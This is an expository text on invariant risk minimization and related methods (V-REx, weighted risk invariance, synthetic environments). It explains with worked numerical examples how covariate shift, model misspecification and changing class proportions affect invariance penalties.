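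A change in v1 does not cause this problem when the noise is constant. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes this case and finds that every rule with a + b = 1 has equal risks across environments. These rules include both the causal rule and the ERM rule, so the penalty leaves ERM's choice unchanged.

A stable rule's risk can therefore change even when nothing is wrong with the rule. *GRIT* (2025) has a theorem that relates the risk in a new environment to three terms: the risk in the old environment, the effect of a shift in the stable features, and the effect of a change in the unstable features. Ignoring the unstable features removes the third term but not the second. For the shape rule, moving from the first environment to the second adds 0.12 to the risk, all of it from the shift in the stable features.

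IRM can still accept the shape, but only if the representation records how neat the digit is. The recorded label agrees with the digit's class in 86% of cases in the first environment and 74% in the second, so if the representation keeps only the class, no single final predictor gives the right probability in both.

*Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) sets a similar condition on quantiles. For a chosen level τ, the label must fall at or below the prediction with probability τ at every value of the selected features, in every environment. With τ = 0.5, half the patients of each age should have a blood pressure below the predicted one. The mix of ages doesn't affect this condition, and the spread of the readings can vary with age as long as their median matches the prediction.

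### Weighting each environment by the other

Wong and colleagues keep the comparison of risks but remove the effect of the mix. They call the shift in question "invariant covariate shift", and illustrate it with hospitals that have different shares of smokers among their patients, although smoking has the same relation to lung cancer in all of them. Their remedy is to weight each example's loss in environment i by how common its stable feature is in environment j:

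Rᵢⱼ(f) = Eᵢ[ pⱼ(X_inv) · ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Here X_inv stands for the stable features and pⱼ for their density in environment j. For the shape rule, each term below is the share of a kind of digit, times its weight, times its error rate:

- First environment: 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.10 + 0.2 · 0.8 · 0.30 = 0.064
- Second environment: 0.2 · 0.8 · 0.10 + 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.30 = 0.064

Both sums contain the same products, so the weighted risks are equal for any rule that uses only the stable features. Wong and colleagues prove this for any pattern of input-dependent noise, provided that the label's distribution given the stable features is the same everywhere. The colour rule has the same error rate on neat and scrawled digits, so its weighted risks are 0.32 · 0.18 = 0.0576 and 0.32 · 0.22 = 0.0704. These differ, and a penalty on the difference now favours shape. The full objective is

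minimise over f: Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ ( Rᵢⱼ(f) − Rⱼᵢ(f) )²

The weights must depend on the stable features alone. Ordinary importance weighting would match the distribution of all the inputs in the second environment, including colour, to that in the first. This would change the relation between shape and label, so that the recorded label would agree with the class of a neat digit in 90.8% of cases instead of 90%.

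Equal weighted risks do not by themselves rule out unstable features, since weights of zero would let every rule pass. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which they do, for linear regression with squared error:

- The label is a linear function of the stable features plus Gaussian noise of constant variance.
- Each unstable feature is a multiple of the label plus Gaussian noise, and the multiple and the noise can differ between environments.
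- There are more environments than unstable features.
- The environments are in "general position", meaning that after weighting they still differ in enough directions.

A linear rule with equal weighted risks must then give the unstable features a coefficient of zero. General position also requires more than twice as many pairs of environments as unstable features, so even one unstable feature requires at least three environments.

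The theorem assumes constant noise, so it does not directly cover input-dependent noise, the case that motivates the method. An extension looks likely, because the terms that cancel in the proof would apparently still cancel. A larger gap is that Wong and colleagues only conjecture that general position holds with probability 1 for the densities they use as weights in practice. They prove it for density ratios, which leave one environment unweighted and multiply the losses in the other by p₁/p₂.

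They prefer densities because ratios can be erratic. Ratios work in the digit example, where they give both environments a risk of 0.14. But if only 1% of the digits in the second environment were neat, each neat digit would count 80 times, and a few mislabelled ones could dominate the comparison. Ratios also fail for inputs that occur in the first environment but never in the second. Density weights are zero for such inputs, so only the ordinary risk term covers them.

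### Learning the weights

The method is circular because its weights require the density of the stable features, which the method is meant to find. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. They train the prediction model with the densities fixed, then fix the prediction model and update a density model for each environment, using the features learned so far. An extra term in the loss penalises low densities. Without it, training could reduce the invariance penalty to zero by finding features on which the environments do not overlap.

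They offer no guarantee that this procedure converges, and it could fail on the digit example. Suppose the model starts with colour as its only feature. The density models then estimate the distribution of colour, and if the classes are balanced, both environments are half red and half green. The weights are therefore uniform, which makes the penalty the same as that of V-REx. A choice between the two rules would again favour colour, and the next density step would produce the same uniform weights.

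This did not happen in a small test with one stable and one unstable Gaussian feature. The model discarded the unstable feature even when it started out relying entirely on that feature, and even though the weights came from the joint density of both features. But Wong and colleagues knew that density exactly, and they caution that results would be less clear for data from an unknown distribution.

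### Digits with uneven label noise

For a larger test, Wong and colleagues changed the label noise in Colored MNIST. They flipped the labels of the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 with probability 5% and the labels of the rest with probability 25%. In a second version they also shifted the mix of digits, putting 65% of the low-noise digits in the first training environment, 5% in the second and 30% in the test environment. If all ten digits are equally common, a classifier that recognizes every digit's shape correctly would have error rates of about 9% and 24% in the two training environments of the shifted version.

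They first replaced the images with two numbers, the digit's value and its colour, and computed the penalties directly, given here in thousandths. Without the shift, the V-REx penalty was 0.0 for the digit rule and 5.4 for the colour rule. With the shift, it was 1.1 for the digit rule and 0.4 for the colour rule, so V-REx favoured the wrong feature. The weighted penalty for the digit rule was 0.0 in both versions, while for the colour rule it was 4.7 without the shift and 0.8 with it.

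The theory predicts the rise in the digit rule's penalty from 0.0 to 1.1, but the reversal also depends on the fall in the colour rule's penalty from 5.4 to 0.4. If that penalty had stayed at 5.4, V-REx would still have favoured the digit rule. In the original benchmark, colour depends only on the recorded label, so a different mix of digits should not affect the colour rule's risks. Wong and colleagues do not explain why the colour rule's penalty fell.

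They then trained networks on the images themselves, with five random seeds per method. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Weighted risk invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven noise only | 53.8 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 75.1 |
| Uneven noise and shifted digits | 51.1 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 74.7 |

V-REx drops 9.2 points under the shift and weighted risk invariance drops 0.4, which fits the theory. But weighted risk invariance is 7.7 points ahead of V-REx even without the shift, when the digit rule has equal risks and V-REx should have no trouble with it. Nearly half of its 16.5-point lead in the shifted version may have some other cause. Wong and colleagues also selected every model on validation data from the test environment. They argue that this better shows what a method can do under a shift, but someone facing a new environment would not have that data.

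On simulated data with twenty features and five classes, the advantage of weighted risk invariance over V-REx did not grow with the shift. When the stable features had the same mean in every environment, weighted risk invariance scored 55.9% and V-REx scored 52.5%. At the largest difference in means, weighted risk invariance scored 56.1% and V-REx scored 56.8%.

Differences are also small on photographs and drawings. Averaged over five data sets from DomainBed, accuracy was 62.0% for ERM, 60.1% for IRM, 61.0% for V-REx and 62.5% for weighted risk invariance. IRM and V-REx fall behind ERM only because of one data set, DomainNet. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples and has no causal motivation, reached 62.6%. All methods started from features that ERM had learned. Wong and colleagues applied the density models to these features without changing them, so nothing restricted the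 weights to stable features.

A second use of the estimated densities is detecting inputs that are unlike the training data. In a test with mirrored digits, they scored 0.595, only slightly better than chance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The confidence of an ERM model scored 0.539.

### IRM's trouble with limited data

IRM also lost 5.9 points when the digits shifted, although unequal risks do not affect it. Wong and colleagues attribute this loss to the amount of data IRM needs. The IRMv1 penalty squares a derivative averaged over all the examples in an environment. If a model violates invariance on only a small share of the examples, the derivative is proportional to that share and the penalty to its square. A violation on 2% of the examples thus produces 1/625 of the penalty that the same violation would produce on half of them, and sampling noise can easily hide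 a penalty that small.

To measure the effect, they moved the stable feature's distributions in two environments gradually apart and searched for classifiers that used the unstable feature slightly but had nearly the lowest possible ERM loss, so that only the penalty could rule them out. The smallest IRM penalty among these classifiers changed considerably as the distributions separated, while the weighted penalty was steadier. In another simulation with a large shift, even as the sample grew, IRM kept selecting classifiers that used the unstable feature, whereas weighted risk invariance soon settled on the stable one. The evidence comes from toy problems. Averaging dilutes rare violations in the weighted penalty too, but its advantage may come from the weights, which concentrate the comparison on inputs common in both environments.

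Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx copes better than IRM when the mix of digits in Colored MNIST shifts. The two findings are compatible because they used the benchmark's uniform label noise, under which V-REx does not penalize the shape rule, whatever the mix. With noise that depends on the digit, V-REx goes from 0.2 points ahead of IRM to 3.1 points behind when the mix shifts. The standard errors in the shifted version are 2.3 points for V-REx and 4.7 for IRM, so it remains uncertain which method does better there.

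### Synthetic environments from a single data set

If the noise is the same at every input, a rule whose risk changes with the mix of inputs cannot be the causal rule. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, turn this into a penalty that needs only one data set and no environment labels. They create the environments by reweighting the data according to a rule's own predictions:

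1. Take a candidate rule g and keep only the examples with a prediction g(X) of at most s. This changes the distribution of the inputs but not that of the label given the inputs.
2. Compare the rule's risk on these examples with its risk on all the data.
3. Repeat for every threshold s, and average the squared differences, each difference first multiplied by the share of examples kept.

The result is zero exactly when the rule's expected squared error is the same at every predicted value. Yang and colleagues prove that checking these thresholds is as good as checking every possible reweighting by the prediction. They add the penalty, with weight λ, to the ordinary risk.

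The causal rule avoids the penalty if, as the paper assumes, the label equals the causal prediction plus noise independent of that prediction. The noise may still be related to other features, such as effects of the label. But if the noise has variance X1², as in the blood pressure example above, the causal rule's squared error grows with the square of its prediction, so the rule is penalized. As λ grows, the method then approaches the lowest-risk rule among those with constant error, and that rule need not be causal.

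When several real environments are available, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty within each one and average the results. The noise level may differ between environments, but within each one it must not vary with the prediction. The method therefore works when one hospital has a noisier instrument, but not when readings are noisier for older patients. Weighted risk invariance, by contrast, allows noise to depend on age but requires patients of the same age to have equally noisy readings in every hospital.

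A rule can have a constant error without being causal. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the ERM rule also has a constant error. Its risk is lower than the causal rule's, so the method selects it at every λ. To identify the causal rule from one data set, Yang and colleagues assume that no rule with a constant error makes predictions correlated with the noise, but a single data set cannot confirm this assumption.

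Yang and colleagues therefore use noise with two separate peaks instead of Gaussian noise in their linear simulation. ERM's squared error was 2.86 on data like the training data, but rose to between 8.93 and 13.86 when the equation for the effect changed. With λ at one million, the new method's error stayed between 4.01 and 4.03 throughout, almost exactly the causal rule's error. On a nonlinear problem, a neural network trained with the new method came closest to the causal rule at λ = 100 or 500, but was farther from it than ERM at λ = 10,000. Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing λ from the data.

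Yang and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, and tested the predictions on cells in which researchers had suppressed genes outside this group of ten. When they trained only on untreated cells, the penalty reduced the worst error over 50 such interventions from 1.113 to 0.741. They chose λ by its test error, and in every run the best value was the largest they tried. When they added data from ten interventions on the original genes to the training set, the worst error was 0.729 with the penalty, 0.688 with a method that compares risks between environments, and 0.677 with both.

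## Covariate shift when the model is too simple

In the examples so far, the model could represent the true relation between the stable feature and the label. An invariance penalty can also reject that feature because the model is too simple to represent this relation. A straight line fitted to a curve has a small slope where the curve is flat and a large one where it is steep, so the relation seems to differ between two environments with different inputs even if the same curve produced all the data.

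This does not happen when the model is rich enough. Suppose only the distribution of the inputs changes, and the model class contains m(x), the expected label at each input x. With squared error, m has the lowest expected loss at every input, so it has the lowest risk under every distribution of inputs. ERM therefore finds m if it has enough data. IRM finds it too, because m satisfies the constraint and no other rule has a lower risk.

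*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for limited data. It assumes a finite set of H candidate models that includes m, and environments that each cover the whole input space. ERM then comes within ν of the lowest risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples exceeds (8L²/ν²)·log(2H/δ), where L is an upper limit on the loss. The bound for IRM has 4H in place of 2H, and IRM also needs a second condition that does not depend on H. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the change from 2H to 4H raises the bound by about 4%.

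They also built a version of Colored MNIST with pure covariate shift. They coloured the digits at random, then selected images by whether colour matched class, so that the two matched in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments and 10% of test cases. They added no label noise, so colour gives no further information about the class once a network has recognised the digit. With 1,000 to 60,000 training images, ERM and IRM had similar test errors. In three other versions, where colour also carried information about label errors, IRM had the lower test error, though in one of them its error was 45%, barely better than guessing.

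### A fixed law that looks like a changing one

Let Y = X1² exactly, with X1 uniform between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 1 and 2 in the other. The best straight line has the slope Cov(X1, Y)/Var(X1) and passes through the point of averages:

- First environment: slope (1/12)/(1/12) = 1, intercept 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6
- Second environment: slope (1/4)/(1/12) = 3, intercept 7/3 − 9/2 = −13/6

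No single line is optimal in both environments, so IRM with a linear final predictor rejects X1, even though the law is fixed and has no noise. Dropping X1 does not satisfy the constraint either, because the best constant prediction is 1/3 in the first environment and 7/3 in the second. IRMv1 checks only the scale of the predictions. The only linear predictors in X1 that it accepts are the constant zero and about 0.35 − 0.22·X1, which falls as X1 rises.

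We can add to this example an effect of the label, X2 = Y + N2, with a noise variance of 0.001 in both environments. The best slope on X2 is 0.989 in the first environment and 0.999 in the second, and both intercepts are below 0.004. X2 therefore comes much closer to passing the test than the cause, X1, does. Using X2 itself as the prediction gives an IRMv1 penalty of 0.000004 in each environment, against 0.11 for 2·X1 − 2/3, the line that ERM would fit to X1 alone. Its risk is also lower, at 0.001 against 0.089. If the sign in the effect's equation flips at test time, so that X2 = −Y + N2, the risk of predicting with X2 rises to 0.8 on the first environment's inputs and 24.8 on the second's, while the line in X1 still has a risk of 0.089 on both.

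The best lines for the two environments would still differ if their ranges of X1 coincided instead of sharing only a single point. Suppose X1 ranges from 0 to 2 in both environments, with 80% of the inputs below 1 in the first and 80% above 1 in the second, evenly spread within each half. The best slopes are then 1.79 and 2.21, and the intercepts are −0.52 and −0.93.

### When fitted coefficients depend on the inputs

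Statisticians know this effect from ordinary regression. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) treats the least-squares slope as a property of the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The least-squares line is the same for every input distribution if and only if the linear model is correct, meaning that the expected label is a linear function of the inputs. If the expected label is not linear, its graph contains three points that do not lie on one line, and inputs concentrated near the first two give a different line from inputs concentrated near the last two.

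The same group extended this to other kinds of regression in *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016). They call a fitted quantity well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. Each quantity is judged separately, so a model can be right in one respect and wrong in another. A slope is well-specified if the expected label is linear in the inputs, and the average noise variance is well-specified if the noise variance is the same at every input. IRM compares best predictors, so for a fixed law it needs only the expected label to be linear. V-REx compares risks, so it also needs the noise variance to be the same at every input. This is why harder examples in one environment could mislead V-REx even when the model had the right form.

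According to *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018), the input distribution is usually ignored because it carries no information about the parameters of a correct model. This reason no longer holds when the model is misspecified, and the effects of the input distribution grow when there are several inputs. Some recent theory of invariance still rules out this problem by assumption. In *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*, Jia and Bradic (2026) allow the relation between the label and all the features to be curved and to differ between environments. However, they assume that the expected label given the stable features is the same linear function in every environment, which excludes the quadratic example.

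Misspecification also adds sampling noise. Buja and colleagues point out that when the true relation is curved, the fitted slope varies from sample to sample even if the labels contain no noise, because each sample has different inputs. With a linear IRM, the best predictor would therefore differ slightly between two samples from the same environment.

### The final predictor and the representation

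Ahuja and colleagues define IRM with two model classes, one for the representation and one for the final predictor. IRM can learn the stable rule only if the representation class contains the right features and the predictor class contains the right function of them.

In the quadratic example, the feature is right but the final predictor is too simple. Either a curved final predictor or a representation that outputs X1² would fix this. With that representation, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. Since Y has no noise, predicting with X1² gives zero risk, lower than X2's 0.001, so ERM, IRM and V-REx would all select X1².

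A more flexible final predictor cannot restore information that the representation discards. Suppose the representation rounds X1 to the nearest whole number. The inputs rounded to 1 lie between 0.5 and 1 in the first environment, with an average label of 0.58, and between 1 and 1.5 in the second, with an average label of 1.58. Any final predictor must give all these inputs the same prediction, so only a finer representation solves the problem.

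IRMv1's final predictor is a single number fixed at 1, so the network that learns the representation must itself be able to represent m. Large networks often can, at least approximately, but a more flexible model can require more environments when some features are unstable. Ahuja and colleagues also prove guarantees for problems with hidden common causes or effects of the label. When the stable relation is a polynomial of degree p in n variables, their result requires a number of environments that grows like n^p. With ten variables, a linear relation would need about ten environments, while quadratic terms would call for on the order of 100, more than most benchmarks have.

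### Misfit that looks like unequal risk

In the quadratic example, the line that ERM fits to X1 alone, 2·X1 − 2/3, has a V-REx penalty of zero because its risk is 4/45, about 0.089, in both environments. This equality depends on the two ranges of X1 being equally wide. If X1 is uniform between 1 and 3 in the second environment, the ERM line is about 2.86·X1 − 1.25, with risks of 0.32 and 0.54. As β grows, V-REx approaches 3·X1 − 1.5, which has a risk of 0.45 in both environments.

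The gap between 0.32 and 0.54 is all misfit, because the labels have no noise. In general, Buja and colleagues split the error of a fitted line into two uncorrelated parts, the nonlinearity that the line misses and the noise that no model can predict. The risk is the sum of their average squares, and V-REx compares only this sum across environments. It therefore moves the fit towards an environment with high risk, whether or not a better fit there can lower the risk by much.

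Moving the fit can help. In an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues describe a model that must label items "costly" or "cheap" and can choose only how often to give each answer. Let q be the share of costly items, p the probability of answering "cheap", u the loss for calling a cheap item costly, and v the loss for calling a costly item cheap. The risk is

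R = (1 − p)·(1 − q)·u + p·q·v

Two environments with different q have equal risks only if p = u/(u + v), and the risk is then uv/(u + v) for every q. With u = 1 and v = 3, V-REx with a large β answers "cheap" a quarter of the time and always has a risk of 0.75. If q is 0.1 and 0.2 in training, ERM always answers "cheap", with risks of 0.3 and 0.6. Both are lower than V-REx's risk, but ERM's risk rises to 3 if all the test items are costly. Minimising the worse of the two training risks would not prevent this, since that model would also always answer "cheap".

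Unavoidable noise reverses this conclusion. If the two ranges again have equal width and the labels above X1 = 1 have a noise variance of 0.2, the best line for the pooled data is still 2·X1 − 2/3, but its risks are now 0.089 and 0.289. Making the risks exactly equal requires a line of about 2.34·X1 − 1.13, which has a risk of 0.24 in both environments. The error in the first environment nearly triples, while the error in the second falls by 0.045. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx does not distinguish underfitting from noise and can force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere.

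### Colored MNIST with shifted inputs

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether sensitivity to the inputs helps when colour is also unstable. They built three variants of Colored MNIST, each with a share p that controls how much the mix of images differs between the two training sets. At p = 0, the sets don't overlap in the property being varied.

- Class imbalance: p is the share of images that show the digits 0 to 4.
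- Digit imbalance: p is the share that show 1, 2, 6 or 7, with the digits 0 and 5 removed.
- Colour imbalance: there are two shades each of red and green, and p is the share of red digits in the first red and of green digits in the first green.

Colour still predicts the label differently in the two training sets, as in the original. With the training settings that Arjovsky and colleagues chose for IRM, V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM in all three variants, averaged over three trials per level of imbalance.

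Those settings might have suited IRM badly under the new conditions, so Krueger and colleagues also tried 340 random settings at each level and counted how often each method exceeded 50% test accuracy. IRM never exceeded 50% when p was small.

| Variant | p | V-REx settings above 50% | IRM settings above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0% |
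| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

The search makes it unlikely that IRM failed because of unlucky settings. It is much weaker evidence that V-REx would work in practice. In two of the three variants, at least 95% of V-REx's settings also failed, and someone without test data would have to find the few that succeeded. The threshold for success is also low, since guessing reaches 50%.

The experiment does not show that misspecification caused the difference. A similar network reached 73% on greyscale digits, close to the maximum, so it was hardly too simple for the task. The label noise was also the same for all digits, so the shape rule should in principle satisfy both penalties. Limited data and difficulty training with the IRM penalty are more likely causes. When Wong and colleagues later made the noise uneven, V-REx lost its advantage.

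Krueger and colleagues note that class imbalance also changes the distribution of the label, while the other two variants change only the mix of shapes or colours. If the digits 0 to 4 make up 10% of one training set and 90% of the other, then after the random flips class 1 makes up 70% of the first and 30% of the second. This by itself changes how well a green digit predicts class 1, so the first row of the table mixes covariate shift with a further shift in colour.

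### Weighting the training data

Importance weighting keeps the simple model but fits it most closely where test inputs are common. Suppose 80% of the training inputs in the quadratic example lie below 1 and 80% of the test inputs lie above 1. Training examples below 1 then get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and those above 1 get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The correction reduces the effective sample size, which a common rule of thumb puts at (Σw)²/Σw², here 31% of the actual size. If only 1% of the training inputs lay above 1 and 99% of the test inputs did, 10,000 weighted examples would be equivalent to about 100 unweighted ones. One compromise is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ordinary least squares and 1 gives the full correction.

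| λ | Weight below 1 | Weight above 1 | Fitted line | Sample worth | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.79·X1 − 0.52 | 100% | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2·X1 − 0.67 | 64% | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.21·X1 − 0.93 | 31% | 0.079 |

The risks assume unlimited data, and with a small sample the middle row could easily beat the last. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, prove that if the model is correct, every λ leads to the same coefficients as the sample grows, so weighting only adds variance. If the model is wrong, a λ below 1 can lead to the wrong line for the test inputs. Since nobody knows in advance how wrong the model is, they fit it at several values of λ and average the fits, with proportions chosen from the data. In large samples, this average does as well as the best possible one if the model is wrong, and puts nearly all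 of its weight on fits close to ordinary least squares if the model is correct.

Shimodaira showed in 2000 that, with a correct model and a large sample, no weighted version of maximum likelihood beats the ordinary one. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that with a correct model no method, even one that uses the test inputs, improves on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. They also show that when the model is wrong and the weights are bounded, weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases.

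Misspecification is less serious if the model class can approach the truth as the data grow, which a straight line cannot do when the truth is X1². Kernel regression searches a large space of smooth functions. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, prove that its weighted fit still converges to the true relation when that relation lies somewhat outside the space. They cap very large weights to keep the estimate stable.

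Importance weighting finds the best rule for one known distribution of inputs, a narrower aim than that of an invariance penalty. It also does not remove unstable features. If X2 is among the inputs and its relation to the label reverses at test time, weights based on the inputs cannot correct for the reversal.

### Models that are almost right

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to count as approximately correct, which would make ordinary training (ERM) sufficient. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that ERM can still have a large error when the model class is only approximately correct. The paper assumes that some model in the class is within ε of the true expected label at every input, and that no input is more than C times as common at test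 as in training. That model's squared error is at most ε² on any test set, but the paper proves that the squared error of the model ERM selects can be close to C·ε², even with unlimited data.

The construction needs only two models. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the first model is off by 0.05 everywhere, while the second is exactly right on 99% of the training inputs and off by 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Both have an average squared error of 0.0025 in training, so a tiny adjustment makes ERM select the second. If the test inputs all come from the 1%, the second model's average squared error is 0.25, a hundred times that of the first.

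They propose disagreement-based regression, which compares each candidate with every other only at inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold. It then selects the candidate that does best in its worst comparison. With a threshold of 0.15, the two models above differ by that much only on the 1%, where the first is clearly better, so the method selects it. The method's long-run test error is at most a constant times ε², whatever the value of C, and it uses no information about the test inputs.

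The guarantee is useful only if some model in the class is nearly right everywhere. Every straight line differs from X1² by at least 0.5 somewhere between 0 and 2, so ε² is already 0.25 here. The method also assumes that the expected label given the inputs does not change, so it protects a rule when the mix of inputs changes, but not when the equation for an effect of the label changes.

### Telling misfit from a real change

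Before discarding a feature that fails an invariance test, one would want to know whether its relation to the label has changed or the model merely fits it badly. A check follows from the definition in *Models as Approximations II*. A misspecified coefficient depends on the input distribution, so give both environments the same one:

1. Choose the feature to examine and a distribution of its values that both environments cover.
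2. Weight the examples in each environment to match this distribution.
3. Fit the same simple model in each and compare the coefficients.

If the expected label given the feature is the same in both environments, the weighted coefficients must agree up to sampling error, however badly the model fits. In the overlapping version of the quadratic example, the unweighted slopes were 1.79 and 2.21. Weighting both environments so that half of the inputs lie below 1 gives a slope of 2 and an intercept of −2/3 in each. If the law in the second environment were Y = 1.2·X1² instead, the weighted slopes would be 2 and 2.4, and the difference would indicate a real change in the law. Weighted risk invariance uses the same idea to compare risks.

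Agreement under one distribution does not prove that the relation is fixed, because two different curves can have the same best-fitting line. Repeating the comparison under several common distributions, such as one concentrated on low values and one on high values, makes this coincidence less likely. As in weighted risk invariance, the weights must depend only on the feature being tested, so the same circularity arises when a neural network has to learn its features.

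A cruder diagnostic needs only one environment. Buja and colleagues compare each coefficient's usual standard error, which assumes the model is correct, with one that doesn't make that assumption. In a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the second standard error ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the first. Such a discrepancy is a sign that the model is wrong in some way, but either curvature or uneven noise can cause it.

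Comparing the environments requires inputs that both contain. In the original example, X1 is below 1 in one environment and above 1 in the other, so no weighting can give them a common distribution. The slopes of 1 and 3 then fit one curve as well as they fit two different laws, unless a richer model can detect the curvature within each range.

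## Class proportions that change when the label causes the features

A more flexible model can fit curved relations because the expected label at each input is the same in every environment. When the label causes the features, that expected label can differ between environments, and then neither a more flexible model nor more data helps. For example, a disease may produce the same symptoms everywhere but be rare in one place and common in another. A patient with a cough is then more likely to have the disease in the place where it is common.

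Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let Y be 1 for the sick and 0 for the healthy, let x be a symptom score, and let π be the prevalence, the share of patients who are sick. Then

P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x) = [ p(x | Y=1) / p(x | Y=0) ] · π/(1 − π)

The left side is the odds of disease at x. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds at x = log[ p(x | Y=1) / p(x | Y=0) ] + log[ π/(1 − π) ]

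The first term depends only on how the disease produces symptoms, so it is the same everywhere. A change in prevalence adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. IRM's requirement that one predictor be optimal in every environment is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule only when prevalence is stable, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a classification model in which the label causes the features, but avoids this conflict by assuming that class proportions are the same in every environment.

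### A stable symptom that exact IRM rejects

Suppose the symptom score has a mean of +1 among sick patients and −1 among healthy ones, with variance 1 in both groups. Half the patients at a general clinic are sick, compared with 90% on a specialist ward.

| | Clinic | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Log-odds of disease | 2x | 2x + 2.20 |
| Score above which disease is the likelier answer | 0 | −1.10 |
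| Probability of disease at x = 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the final predictor has a slope and an intercept, the best slope is 2 in both places, but the best intercept is 0 at the clinic and 2.20 on the ward. No single predictor is optimal in both places, so using the symptom violates the exact IRM constraint. Dropping the symptom doesn't satisfy the constraint either, because the best constant prediction is 0.5 at the clinic and 0.9 on the ward.

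A feature whose relation to the disease changes between environments can still pass if the change exactly offsets the difference in prevalence. Suppose staff mark some of the files. At the clinic they mark 19% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, and on the ward 95% of the sick and 45% of the healthy. In both places, 95% of the patients with a mark are sick and 45% of those without one, so exact IRM accepts the mark. If the mark and the symptom are independent among the sick and among the healthy, the two together also pass, because the probability of disease given the mark already accounts for prevalence. IRM then keeps the stable symptom only in combination with the unstable mark. At another clinic, with a prevalence of 50% but the ward's marking rates, the combined rule gives a marked patient with x = 0 a 0.95 probability of disease, while the correct probability is 0.68.

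Whether a change in class proportions has this effect depends on the direction of causation. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that predicting human annotations is a causal problem, since the annotator looks at the image and then chooses the label. In Colored MNIST, a change in the mix of digits changes the class proportions, but a digit from 5 to 9 still belongs to class 1 in 75% of cases. Wang and Veitch treat the benchmark as anticausal, which amounts to assuming that the mix of shapes within each class stays fixed, rather than the probability of each class given the digit. If someone selected images by their recorded label until class 1 made up 90%, a digit from 5 to 9 would belong to class 1 in 96% of cases, up from 75%, and a digit from 0 to 4 in 75%, up from 25%.

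### The symmetry that saves IRMv1 and V-REx

The practical penalties are zero for the predictor 2x in this example. As with the neat and scrawled digits, a fixed classifier's risk is a weighted average, with its average loss L₁ on the sick and L₀ on the healthy as the two terms. Its risks in two environments with prevalences π₁ and π₂ therefore differ by (π₁ − π₂)·(L₁ − L₀). When the prevalences differ, the risks are equal only if the classifier has the same average loss on both classes. This holds for 2x because the two groups are mirror images. With the usual classification loss, its risk is 0.356 both at the clinic and on the ward, so the V-REx penalty is zero.

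The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is also a class-weighted average. By the same symmetry, its two class averages are equal, and since 2x is optimal at the clinic, both must be zero. The IRMv1 penalty on 2x is therefore zero at any prevalence. The penalty depends only on errors in the scale of the predictions, while a change in prevalence shifts their optimal intercept. In this example, the gap between IRMv1 and the full form of IRM happens to preserve a good feature, but Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, trace IRM's failures on simple problems to a gap of this kind.

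The accepted predictor loses accuracy on the ward. The table gives error rates for four thresholds, including the one ERM would learn from equal amounts of clinic and ward data.

| Rule: answer "sick" above | Clinic (50% sick) | Ward (90% sick) | New hospital (20% sick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, accepted by both penalties | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| −0.42, ERM | 18.0% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| −1.10, best on the ward | 27.9% | 7.0% | 43.5% |
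| 0.69, best in the new hospital | 21.2% | 34.6% | 11.2% |

On the ward, the accepted rule has a higher error rate than calling everyone sick, which is wrong in 10% of cases. But the rule's error rate is the same at any prevalence, which is useful if nobody knows the prevalence at the next hospital.

The symmetry breaks if healthy people's scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The correct log-odds at the clinic become 0.32 + 1.25x − 0.375x², and this predictor has an average loss of 0.42 on the sick and 0.52 on the healthy. Its risk is 0.47 at the clinic and 0.43 on the ward, so V-REx penalises it. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero at the clinic but 0.014 on the ward. Both methods now penalise the predictor that is correct for balanced classes, even though the disease affects scores in the same way in both places.

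Equalising the risks can then do harm. With a threshold of 0, the error rates are 23.4% at the clinic and 17.4% on the ward. A threshold of 1/3 makes both 25.2%. V-REx, applied to these error rates with a large β, would raise the error in both training environments to protect against high error at a hospital where almost everyone is healthy.

### Labels that are quantities

The same thing happens in regression. Let X = Y + N, where the noise N has variance 1 and Y has mean zero. The best slope for predicting Y from X is

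Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + 1)

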